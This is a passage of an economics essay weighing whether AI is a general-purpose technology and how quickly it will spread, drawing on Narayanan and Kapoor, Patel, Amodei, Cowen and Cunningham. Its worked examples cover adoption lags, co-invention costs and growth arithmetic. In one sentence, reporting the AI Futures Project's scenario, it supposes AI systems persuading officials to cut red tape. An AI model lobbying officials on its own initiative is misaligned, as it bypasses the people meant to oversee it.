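To test this, they classified 95,840 AI publications from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of new AI papers were outside computer science. Between 2004–06 and 2013–15, the number of papers on learning systems rose from 271 to 970 in neuroscience and from 231 to 516 in medicine, but hardly changed in mathematics. Researchers in many fields had evidently taken up learning systems, though counting papers can't show whether this made them more productive.

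The evidence that Baily and colleagues give for generative AI has the same limitation. Scientists made up 0.9 percent of American employment, but the kinds of work they do accounted for 6.4 percent of requests to Anthropic's Claude. That is heavy use, but tasks directly connected with scientific discovery made up only 0.9 percent of requests. Early versions of the 2025 paper also cited a study reporting that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. The economists removed that study after its author's university questioned whether the work was genuine. They nevertheless concluded in *Generative AI*, in May 2026, that the technology is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. Their evidence supports the claim about general-purpose technology better than the claim about invention.

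In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better general-purpose technology (a higher z) raises the payoff from each unit of the user's own technology, T. An invention in the method of invention instead lowers the user's research cost, C(T).

Suppose the payoff is z × T and research costs T²/2. The next unit of T then adds z to the payoff and T to the cost, so the user stops at T = z, and doubling z doubles T. If a higher z also makes research cheaper, so that it costs T²/(2z), the next unit costs T/z and the user stops at T = z². Raising z from 1 to 2 then quadruples T. A technology of both types can therefore lead its users to invent much more than a better motor would.

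### Prediction or problem-solving?

The generic function of the electric motor was rotary motion, and that of the semiconductor was binary logic. In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe the generic function of machine learning as prediction, by which they mean using the information one has to fill in information one lacks, about the present as well as the future. A bank can predict whether a borrower will repay, and a hospital can predict whether a scan shows a tumour. As with binary logic, some uses were not obvious beforehand, such as translation, which few people would have described as predicting what a translator would write.

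A bank that buys better predictions must still decide how much risk to take, rewrite its lending rules and retrain its staff. It therefore remains the inventor in its own application sector, as a factory owner was with motors. Cockburn and colleagues saw the AI of their time similarly, and contrasted its successes with the "general problem solver" that early researchers had wanted. Those successes were in fairly narrow tasks, such as recognising faces or playing the board game Go, and required a good deal of human planning.

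That contrast has weakened since 2019. A language model still produces text by predicting what comes next, but "problem-solving" describes the service its customers buy better than "prediction" does, at least for tasks the system can handle. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a faulty program, for example, the tool reads the files, changes them and runs the tests.

If AI's generic function is problem-solving, the supplier's product can do some of the inventing that the theory assigns to users. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues suggested that once language models were good enough, they could help build the software that makes them useful, which would reduce the cost and expertise needed.

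This could happen in two ways. In the first, a hospital uses AI to design a scheduling system. The hospital still invents the system and pays for it, but its research costs less. In the second, the AI company sells the hospital a finished system that the company's AI designed. The company is then working in the application sector as well as supplying it, so the theory's boundary between supplier and application sector starts to disappear.

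The second arrangement would also change the incentives. In the earlier example, a supplier and a user could each invest 4, but neither did because investing would have raised the investor's half of the return by at most 3.5. A single company that made both investments and kept the whole return would spend 8 and receive 9, so it would invest. But it would have to charge for the full benefit, and competitors or a hospital that bargained hard could prevent that. It would also have no reason to count the benefits other industries got from using the improved AI.

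The hospital would also still have its patient records, its knowledge of how the wards run and the authority to accept or reject a new schedule. An AI company can't supply those by improving its model, so the hospital would still have to do part of the work, even with an AI that was very good at solving problems.

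## Does being a general-purpose technology imply slow spread?

A hospital that buys an AI scheduling system still has to change its shifts, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Similar work delayed the gains from electric motors and computers, and many economists expect it to delay the gains from AI. Their case is strongest when AI is a tool that people must fit into their own work.

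The simplest version of their argument relies on resemblance alone. The economist DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, points out that steam, electricity and computing were all slow to raise measured productivity, and concludes that AI will probably follow the same path. (MAMLM is his abbreviation for "modern advanced machine-learning models".)

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give causes as well as precedents. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it, and that it will change the economy over decades. They argue that AI methods, applications and adoption each move at their own pace. Narayanan's slides list what slows each stage and how researchers can track it:

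| Stage | How researchers track it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Trials of how much a tool helps professionals | The last stretch of development, and unreliable results |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

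The gap between developing a method and applying it is wide where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, because better software let developers test them in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed. Developers may also have to repeat this kind of learning in each industry and, for complex work, in each firm, because much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten.

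Safety concerns also slow the adoption of existing methods. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to check, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer.

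Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to remain generally slow in such high-stakes uses. But their survey's findings have another possible explanation. Complex methods often predict little better than simple ones on small tables of data about individuals, so the courts and agencies may have had little to gain by switching.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AGI in "AGI is not a milestone", an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and affected the war immediately. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would not shock the economy, because other firms would still have to develop products with it, train their staff and reorganise, and governments would have to adapt their laws. They add that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to tasks it can't yet do, which makes a sudden loss of most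 jobs less likely. These arguments assume that people, rather than AI, will still do the adapting.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of its view as an account of causes rather than a set of forecasts. It argues that AI has its effects when people use it, and that many limits on its use lie outside the system and can't be removed by improving it. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. The guide accepts that companies can now release a new model to users instantly, but holds that this has made diffusion only slightly faster. It also says that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

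Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the causes of slow adoption, so pointing out that AI is unlike a steam engine does not refute their case for a delay. These causes explain why the economy changes more slowly than the models do, but not how much more slowly. People may need months to form new habits, and a government may need anything from weeks to generations to change a law. Their figure of "decades" depends on a comparison with earlier technologies. They cite the nearly forty years that American factories took to benefit from electricity, and say we should expect AI to take decades because electricity, computers and the internet each did.

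### Speed and the definition

Neither the three criteria that Baily and colleagues use nor the six characteristics from Bekar and colleagues specify how fast a technology must spread. Innovational complementarity is a reason to expect some delay, because users have to invent ways to use the technology. But that might take only a week for an office working out a new way to answer letters, or years for a manufacturer designing a new kind of factory. The laser had all six characteristics and fitted into existing shops and hospitals without forcing them to reorganise.

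The stricter definition requires a "protracted aggregate impact", so any technology that meets it must take a long time to have its full effect. Nobody can yet show that AI meets it, because AI's impact has not had time to be protracted. Classifying AI by the looser definition and then inferring slowness from the stricter one changes the meaning of the term partway through the argument.

### Models of slump and boom

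Economic theory once seemed to explain why a general-purpose technology would spread slowly. In the 1990s Helpman and Trajtenberg built growth models in which a new general-purpose technology causes a slump followed by a boom. In these models, the technology is useless until people have developed enough components for it (the machines and other inputs that work with it), and developing them takes workers away from making goods.

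A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose that

output = q × n × L

where q is the quality of the general-purpose technology, n is the number of components available for it and L is the number of workers making goods. The old technology has a quality of 1 and 10 components, so 100 workers produce 1,000 units. A new technology arrives with a quality of 2 but no components. Twenty workers leave production to develop some, and finish one a year.

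| Year | New components ready | Technology in use | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Old | 1,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | Old | 800 |
| 6 | 6 | New | 960 |
| 7 | 7 | New | 1,120 |
| 10 | 10 | New | 1,600 |

Firms switch only when 2 × n is greater than 10, so output stays low for five years and passes its old level in the seventh. If the developers finished one component a month instead, output would pass its old level in the seventh month. The equation produces a slump and a boom in both cases, but how long they last depends on how fast components are finished, which the modeller has to choose.

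Bekar and colleagues point out that theorists designed these early models to produce slumps and surges, which economists had been trying to explain since the Solow paradox. The results depend on assumptions that conflict with history. One is that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time. Another is that everyone recognises a new one when it arrives and can foresee its value over its whole life.

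In most later models, the slump is not inevitable. In Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey's 2011 model, several general-purpose technologies overlap at different stages, and nobody can foresee how any of them will turn out. Over many runs, they found no consistent link between a technology's arrival and a change in growth, because the effects of different technologies usually cancelled out. This fits the history of railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology, none of which had a clear slump and surge.

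However, the later models are not evidence that AI will spread quickly. A technology can spread slowly without causing a slump, and the technologies in Carlaw and Lipsey's model do spread slowly. But Carlaw and Lipsey assumed this because historians had observed it, rather than deriving it from the technologies' other characteristics, so the theory can't independently confirm the historical pattern.

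### A small class, chosen in hindsight

Steam, electricity and computing, the three standard cases, took roughly 80, 40 and 25 years to have their main effect on productivity, an average of 48 years. Each lag was shorter than the one before, and if they kept shrinking at the same average rate, the next would be about 14 years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the average puts AI's main effect on productivity in about 2070, and the trend puts it in about 2036. Three cases are too few to show which estimate is more reliable. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the lag as substantial for steam and electricity but does not say the same of computing, which gives the trend some support.

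More examples of general-purpose technologies would help answer this question, but economists disagree about which technologies qualify, and some dispute even electricity. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou found in 2014 that electricity had brought only modest productivity gains, and concluded that the theory of general-purpose technologies was of doubtful use.

Another difficulty is that people tend to rely on one favourite case. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, considers electrification a good precedent but would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, which makes it harder to credit a technology with a boom just because the boom came a few decades later. The boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early, which suggests that a payoff can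 be brief as well as late.

Economists also recognise general-purpose technologies mainly in hindsight. Some promising candidates have fallen short. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, have many of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use.

Choosing cases in hindsight could bias the base rate in either direction, and nobody has measured either effect. Candidates that spread too slowly are never classed as general-purpose technologies, so the recorded lags may understate the likely lag for a new candidate like AI. But economists developed the theory partly because the slow payoff from computers puzzled them, and their particular interest in slow cases may make the recorded lags too long.

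### When the clock starts

The lag for electricity depends on the start date. DeLong starts with the dynamo in the 1870s and gets nearly half a century. Narayanan and Kapoor start with Thomas Edison's first central power station, opened in 1882, and get nearly forty years. Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1 percent rule puts the start at 1894. An earlier book by Bekar and colleagues emphasised the practical dynamo of 1867, but they now think no single date is adequate, because a general-purpose technology is a body of knowledge that grows over time. If the factory productivity boom began in 1920, the lag is 53 years from 1867, 38 from 1882 and 26 from 1894.

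AI has at least three possible starting dates: 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name; 2012, when AlexNet appeared; and 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The table adds each of electricity's lags to each of these dates.

| AI's starting date | 26-year lag | 38-year lag | 53-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1982 | 1994 | 2009 |
| 2012 | 2038 | 2050 | 2065 |
| 2022 | 2048 | 2060 | 2075 |

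The forecasts range from 1982 to 2075, though all are based on the history of one technology. The first row is plainly wrong, since AI had not transformed productivity by 2009. A careful forecaster would match similar events, perhaps the practical dynamo with AlexNet and Edison's power station with ChatGPT, and get two similar dates, 2065 and 2060. But someone who regards the commercial expert systems of the 1980s as AI's first real product would match the events differently and get a date around 2020.

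AI's spread may not have its own timeline. The economist Perez (2024) argues that AI belongs to a larger technological revolution that began with microprocessors, continued with the internet and is only partway through its diffusion. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI is a new general-purpose technology, an extension of information technology, part of a broader general-purpose technology based on data, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

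If Perez is right, firms have already done much of the slow work. They have computers, digital records and staff who are used to software, so AI could spread quickly from here. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that earlier software has already produced many of the available gains, so AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

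The early years of a technology provide little evidence on this question. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. He considers these figures a good fit with the view of AI as normal technology. They do fit that view well, but they would also fit a lag of only ten or fifteen years.

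### Benefit against the cost of co-invention

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by asking what decides the speed of adoption, instead of which class AI belongs to. Agrawal and colleagues argue that research on general-purpose technologies has concentrated on the cost of co-invention, which they all have in common, and neglected their benefits, which differ. Steam supplied power and the internet made communication cheaper. A firm adopts when

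benefit − price > cost of co-invention

Suppose the cost of co-invention varies evenly across firms from 0 to 200, and the gain from adopting, meaning the benefit minus the price, starts at zero and rises by 5 a year. Half of the firms will have adopted after 20 years, when the gain reaches 100. If the gain rises by 20 a year instead, half will have adopted after 5 years. If the gain rises by 5 a year but co-invention costs every firm half as much, half will have adopted after 10 years. The technology can be equally general in all three cases.

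The study of internet adoption by American businesses in 2000 shows both sides of the comparison. It sorted internet uses by the skill they required and by whether they connected an establishment with the outside world.

| | Communication within the establishment | Communication with others |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, such as email and internal web pages | No consistent difference | More common in smaller places |
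| Advanced, such as online sales and management systems | More common in large cities | No consistent difference |

The need for expertise favoured firms in cities, but communication with others was worth more to remote firms. For uses that had both features, such as online sales, the two effects seem to have cancelled out. A forecast based only on co-invention costs would have missed the early spread of email and web browsing outside cities.

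The benefit of AI to one user can also depend on how many others have it. DeLong gives the example of a technology that lets everyone write three times as fast, and so gives everyone three times as much to read. If a person spends a share w of the working day writing and the rest reading, the same job now takes

w/3 + 3(1 − w)

of a day. This is less than 1 only if w is more than three-quarters. Someone who spends 90 percent of the day writing finishes in 60 percent of the time, while someone who spends half the day writing needs 167 percent. The example assumes that AI does not help with reading, which is too pessimistic for a tool that summarises documents. But it explains how individuals could adopt AI quickly with little gain in output.

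Co-invention for AI often means getting people to agree. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a study of 246,265 visits to a hospital emergency department, in which an AI system predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors did. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order catheterisation, a definitive but invasive test that costs about $28,000, or start with a stress test, which is less accurate but costs about $4,000. Agrawal and colleagues use rough figures for costs and benefits to work out what a doctor and a hospital administrator would each prefer.

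| Predicted chance of a heart attack | Doctor's choice | Administrator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send the patient home | Send the patient home |
| 15% | Stress test | Stress test |
| 50% | Stress test | Catheterisation |
| 99% | Catheterisation | Catheterisation |

About 15 percent of the patients needed treatment. If staff can't tell which patients are at higher risk, the doctor and the administrator agree on a stress test for everyone. A better AI system might sort the same patients into some with almost no risk and others with a 50 percent risk, and the two would then disagree about the second group. The administrator could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors might resist and a regulator might step in. A hospital that expects this conflict might not adopt the system, even though patients would do better with it. An improvement in AI can therefore make co-invention harder,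 at least until the predictions become nearly certain.

Suppliers can also reduce the cost of adoption. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, much as the Detroit Edison Company once lent out motors with free engineering advice. AI should therefore spread soonest in uses where the gain is large and little has to change. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the timescale to differ between sectors. But the account of benefits and costs gives no reason to expect every sector to take decades, and it lets a forecaster revise the estimate for one use without waiting to see how the whole technology spreads.

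### Farming and industry as precedents

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts the usual lesson from electricity and the digital computer that general-purpose technologies transform societies very gradually and at different times in different places. But he argues that AI could also belong to a much rarer class. If it eventually replaces human labour in most work, the better comparisons are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

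Farming and industrialisation both took longer to spread than electrification, so using them as the reference class for AI does not by itself produce a faster forecast. Farming began in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago and took some five thousand years to reach Britain. Industrialisation began in Britain in the eighteenth century and is still incomplete in many countries.

The comparison does change the size of the expected effect, because electricity was one of several technologies that kept an industrial economy growing, while farming and industry each replaced one kind of economy with another. Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution was essentially a new method of invention rather than a period of rapid productivity growth. On that reading, even a revolutionary technology may add little to output in its first decades.

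Garfinkel's class has only two members, so it is an even weaker source of base rates than the three standard general-purpose technologies. It also includes no technology that took over the work of adapting to it, since people cleared the fields and designed the mills.

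## Would an AI that can do any human job still spread slowly?

No earlier technology has adapted itself to its users, but we can ask which causes of past delays such a technology would remove. This section considers AGI in the full sense, meaning AI that can do every task a human can. *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft by the economist Cunningham, includes rare skills and physical work done through a robot among those tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so the arguments below are hypothetical.

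### Hiring a worker or installing a tool

Companies can take years to reorganise around a new machine, but they hire new staff all the time. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses this difference to argue against people who expect AGI to spread slowly. He points to skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants, who find jobs or start firms soon after they arrive, without the economy having to reorganise first. An AI with the same abilities could fit in the same way.

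Byrnes (2025) argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that the words "labour" and "capital" are part of the reason economists misjudge future AI. AGI would consist of chips, software, electricity and robots, so economists would tend to class it as capital and expect it to behave like other equipment. But people have to find uses for other equipment, whereas AGI could learn a trade or found a company on its own.

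In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the immigrant comparison and applies it to the AI of 2025. He calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for AI's small economic effect, meaning a comforting excuse for abilities the models lack. He argues that a model that matched an office worker would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had already learned.

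Hiring people is also risky, since an employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones. Suppose a good hire brings a firm 20, a bad one costs it 40, and one hire in four is bad. The average hire then brings in 5. A firm that could copy a worker it already knew was good would get 20 every time. Patel concludes that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such workers, and that the far smaller revenue of AI companies shows how much the models still can't do.

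Research on immigration supports part of the comparison. IZA World of Labor's *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance* reports that highly skilled immigrants have better job prospects and integrate better than less skilled ones. The economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, quotes a study by Kwon, Lee and Monras of a 2016 US rule change that let foreign science and engineering students work in the country for longer after graduating. Places that gained more of these graduates also gained more firms, and demand for skilled American workers rose there.

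The same study shows a limit of the comparison. The graduates already had the skills before 2016, and only their permission to work changed. With that permission, immigrants can sign contracts, hold professional licences and answer for their mistakes in court. An AI can do none of these things under present law, so a person or company has to take responsibility for it. Immigrants also arrive in fairly small numbers relative to the existing workforce, and most use desks, vehicles and machines that employers already have. A hundred million new AI workers would need a lot of new equipment.

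Patel put his view to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that diffusion is a real obstacle even for a product that works. A developer at a large company could start using Claude Code as quickly as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it, their leaders have to justify the expense, and someone has to plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He thinks it might take one or two years, or at most five, for AI revenue to reach trillions of dollars after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

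Amodei sells the product, so he has good information about these delays but also a reason to blame customers when sales are slow. Patel could reply that companies skip most of these steps when they hire a contractor. But an AI can read every file in the company on its first morning, and a contractor can't. That speed makes the AI easy to onboard, but it also gives a security department a reason to review it carefully.

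### The most eager adopters

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about high-stakes work comes from cautious institutions, such as courts, hospitals and child-protection agencies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that such institutions are a poor guide to the speed of adoption because the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

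The sepsis tool that did so badly in hospitals needed management's approval, a large payment, a connection to the hospital's computers and training for the staff. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing without any of that. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. This is good evidence that individuals can use AI without waiting for a slow organisation to adopt it, but weaker evidence that the organisation changes, since the doctor still sees the same patients on the same wards and follows the same rules.

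The AI Futures Project's larger argument depends on adoption by very few groups: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of what they do internally, and they know best how to use their own products. If AI took over their research, capabilities could rise enormously before a typical hospital had reorganized its shifts. The resulting systems might then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, since someone has to build robots and refit factories, but thinks they can be overcome.

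If this is right, AI could change the speed of research or the balance of military power while national output hardly changed. Forecasts of output are different because they depend on the average adopter. In growth accounting, a sector's contribution to economic growth is its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth. A sector with a 10 percent share that doubles its output in a year adds 10 percentage points. If its products then become so cheap that its share falls to 2 percent, another doubling adds only 2 points.

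*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) makes this shrinking share its first argument. Sectors where productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy, and many of them are run or subsidised by governments. Cowen, a university professor, says that sitting in on a faculty senate meeting would convince a doubter. As AI makes other sectors more efficient, the slow sectors' share of the economy grows.

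However, a firm that adopts a technology early doesn't always have to wait for slower firms to adopt it. People could book flights online without travel agencies reorganising around the internet, because they could use the airlines' websites. Similarly, an AI that could found and run a company could compete with a badly organised insurer instead of trying to reform it. This works where the law lets new firms enter the market and customers can switch. Competition would have much less effect on a police force, or on a university whose degrees people value for the university's name.

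### The six causes of delay

Steam, electricity and computing spread slowly for six main reasons. An AI that could do any human job would affect each of them differently.

| Cause of delay | Effect of such an AI |
|---|---|
| Early versions are poor or costly | Quality is no longer a problem, but cost may be |
| Existing equipment is still worth running | Much less of an obstacle |
| Users have to co-invent | The AI does most of the design, but trials still take time |
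| Workers and managers have to learn | Workers' learning nearly disappears, but owners and customers still have to learn |
| Suppliers have to build networks and infrastructure | Shorter, but still a matter of years |
| Rules and institutions have to adapt | Largely unchanged |

An AI that can do any human job is capable enough by definition, but it may cost too much to run. At 30 an hour, it is cheaper than a lawyer who charges 100 but more expensive than a cleaner who earns 15. If its price halves every year, it becomes cheaper than the cleaner during the second year. In a country where cleaners earn 2, that takes almost four years. These waits are short compared with the eighty years steam took to spread, but they depend on how quickly the price falls.

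Old equipment would slow adoption less, because an AI that could do any human job could, almost by definition, use the same equipment people do. In an office, it would use the same screens and programs as the staff. In a factory, it would need a robot body, but the robot could use the existing lathe. A new layout might still be better, as it was with electric motors, but the owner could benefit without one.

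General intelligence should help most with co-invention, since the AI could redesign the work itself. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at a business school, gives a reason for caution in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He describes a chief executive who, when a manager showed him a map of how the company really operated, put his head on the table and admitted that his control over its operations had been imaginary. Mollick connects this with the "garbage can" theory of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers are thrown together without much order. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* summarises his complaint as a mismatch between the tidy steps that companies build into their AI agents and the disorder of real business processes. An agent that followed the official procedure might automate steps that no employee actually carries out.

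A new human manager also lacks this unwritten knowledge, and deals with that by asking people what they actually do. An AI could question the whole staff in a day. Some of them might not answer fully, especially if they expected the AI to take their jobs, and some could not put what they know into words. Unwritten knowledge would still be an obstacle for an AI that can ask questions as a good colleague would, but a less serious one than it is for a tool that can't.

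Mollick also leaves open whether an AI needs to understand the process. The AI researcher Rich Sutton calls it the "bitter lesson" of his field that general methods with a lot of computing power have beaten methods built on experts' knowledge. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) questions how far that pattern extends. Perhaps an AI could aim at good results and find its own way to them. But it would need results to learn from, and it can't get those until the work is done. A shop can test a new Christmas staffing plan only once a year. A chain with a thousand shops can test a thousand plans in one season, but it still has to wait until Christmas for the results.

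Patel thinks the main thing current models lack is the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said she had to judge whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are useful. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, and a company can't set up a training project for every small task. A human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections. An AI able to do any job could do the same, then pass the skill on to its copies. If a job takes six months to learn, a thousand new employees spend a combined five hundred years learning it, while an AI could learn it once in six months and then be copied a thousand times.

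The company's owners and customers could still slow adoption. Engineers were slow to see the main benefit of electric motors. Unlike a motor, an AI could explain its own benefits, but shareholders might reasonably distrust its advice to use more AI.

Construction would take longer to speed up. Amodei says a data centre takes one or two years to build or reserve, and that doubt about demand makes companies order less. If Anthropic bought enough computing power to support a trillion dollars of yearly revenue and earned only 800 billion, he says, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Slow diffusion can therefore limit the supply of AI as well as its use. Robots could eventually build data centres, power stations and more robots, but today's factories would have to make the first robots.

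Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In his account of an economy with AGI, machines take over all the work that growth depends on. Output then grows as computing power expands, so growth is limited by chips and electricity instead of human labour.

Cowen's argument is strongest on law and regulation. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, progress will be limited by how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. A regulator that can review 50 drugs a year would still approve at most 50, although companies could submit their best candidates. Amodei points out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach the public, and that polio survives in a few places decades after scientists developed a vaccine. Governments can move faster when enough people demand it, but even then the last stretch of distribution is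 slow.

Cunningham replies that rules would have to become more and more restrictive to hold back an economy whose potential was growing explosively, and that the rewards for evading them, or for leaving the country that imposed them, would grow as well. This argument is convincing for a rule that only protects an occupation, such as a ban on AI accountants, but less so for drug trials, which patients want. People who expect to lose their jobs might also vote for tighter rules just as those rules became more expensive.

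Trust and liability depend partly on statistical evidence, and intelligence does little to reduce how much is needed. A hospital that wants to be 95 percent sure that an AI makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000 needs a record of about 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake. Ten thousand copies of the AI could build that record in a day if there were enough patients and such mistakes showed up at once, but if the harm takes five years to appear, adding copies won't shorten the wait. Somebody also has to pay for any harm, and an insurer will want the same record before setting a price.

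Such an AI would therefore remove the main causes of slow adoption in software, accounting and most other office work, but more of the causes would remain in medicine, construction and government.

### The arithmetic of a twenty-year delay

Cunningham argues that even a long diffusion lag would not matter much if AGI expanded fast enough. He imagines 100 million AIs, each equal to one human worker, and doubles their number every year. The starting number is roughly how many advanced AI chips are likely to exist in 2030, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, which amounts to counting one H100 as one worker. He then assumes that output lags behind its potential with a half-life of 20 years, which he considers a very cautious reading of Comin and Mestieri's research.

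To see how this works, let P be potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone already made full use of AI, and let Y be actual output. Each year, output closes a fixed share k of the gap:

dY/dt = k(P − Y)

If P grows at a steady rate g, Y eventually grows at the same rate and stays at a constant fraction of P. At that point gY = k(P − Y), which gives

Y/P = 1/(1 + g/k)

The delay is the number of years since potential output was at the level that actual output has now reached. Potential grows by a factor of e^(gτ) in τ years, so the delay is

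τ = ln(1 + g/k)/g

A half-life of 20 years means k = ln(2)/20, or about 0.035. The rate g must be continuously compounded, so it is 0.69 for something that doubles every year. The table also gives results for a half-life of 80 years.

| Growth of potential output | Delay, 20-year half-life | Delay, 80-year half-life | Actual output as a share of potential, 20-year half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 23 years | 60 years | 64% |
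| 10% a year | 14 years | 26 years | 27% |
| Doubling every year | 4.4 years | 6.3 years | 5% |

The delay falls from 23 years to 4.4, although people adopt no faster, because potential output has become so large that a twentieth of it exceeds everything the economy could have produced five years earlier. By another measure adoption is much worse, since 95 percent of what AI could do goes unused.

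These are the delays once growth has settled down. If output starts at its potential and the doubling then begins, the first years look like this:

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth of actual output during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.24 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 8 | 256 | 12.9 | 89% |

Cunningham says output would be well over twice its starting level after five years and would then roughly double every year. The equation supports the first claim, but it puts the annual near-doubling a few years later than he suggests. Growth in the first year would be an ordinary 1.5 percent, so economic statistics would show almost no sign of the coming acceleration.

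Some of his other figures need correcting. With a labour share of two-thirds and fixed capital, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 percent. He gives a third, which understates his case. But if 100 million AIs join about 167 million American workers and the number of AIs then doubles, the total workforce grows from 267 million to 367 million, or 37 percent, which raises output by about 24 percent. Growth approaches 59 percent only as the AIs come to outnumber the people. These corrections hardly change his conclusion, since the delay would be 5.8 years if potential output grew by 59 percent a year instead of doubling.

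He also says, following a standard model by the economist Charles Jones, that productivity would grow 20 times as fast if the research workforce grew 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent. Jones's model uses continuously compounded rates, so the factor is about 14, and it applies only in the long run.

The assumptions matter much more than these slips. One is that AI can replace human labour completely. Cowen rejects this, and doubts that economists can treat AI simply as more labour, more capital or higher productivity. He compares it to Star Trek technology landing in our backyard, which we would have to work out how to combine with everything else we do. He also uses the O-ring model, in which the weakest part of a process limits the whole. Once AI is very good, the weakest part is the human who works with it, so improving the AI further helps little.

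Cunningham argues that if a human is holding things up, the AI can't yet do that human's job and so isn't AGI. This follows from his definition, and Restrepo makes the same assumption. But it doesn't cover cases where the law requires a person or the customer wants one. Cunningham thinks a taste for human service would keep some people in work without stopping the output of everything else from doubling. He adds that buyers have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings.

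Another assumption is that potential output keeps doubling whatever happens to actual output. But chips, robots and power stations come from actual output. If that is only 5 percent of potential, there is far less to invest than there would be if the economy produced at its potential, and potential may stop doubling. Cunningham expects land, energy and minerals to limit growth eventually, but he doesn't say when.

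The equation also assumes that output closes 3.5 percent of its gap with potential each year. In the fifth year the gap is about thirty times the size of the original economy, so closing even 3.5 percent of it means adding another economy of the original size within a year. Historical half-lives come from technologies that required nothing like this from their users. If each improvement instead took 20 years to reach users, because of trials, construction and legislation, output would equal what potential had been 20 years earlier, however fast potential grew.

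Some real delays shrink when there is more to gain, and others are fixed. A company copying a successful competitor moves faster the further behind it is, but a five-year medical trial takes five years however valuable the treatment. Cunningham's short delay therefore holds only for work that people speed up when they have more to gain.

### What economists expect

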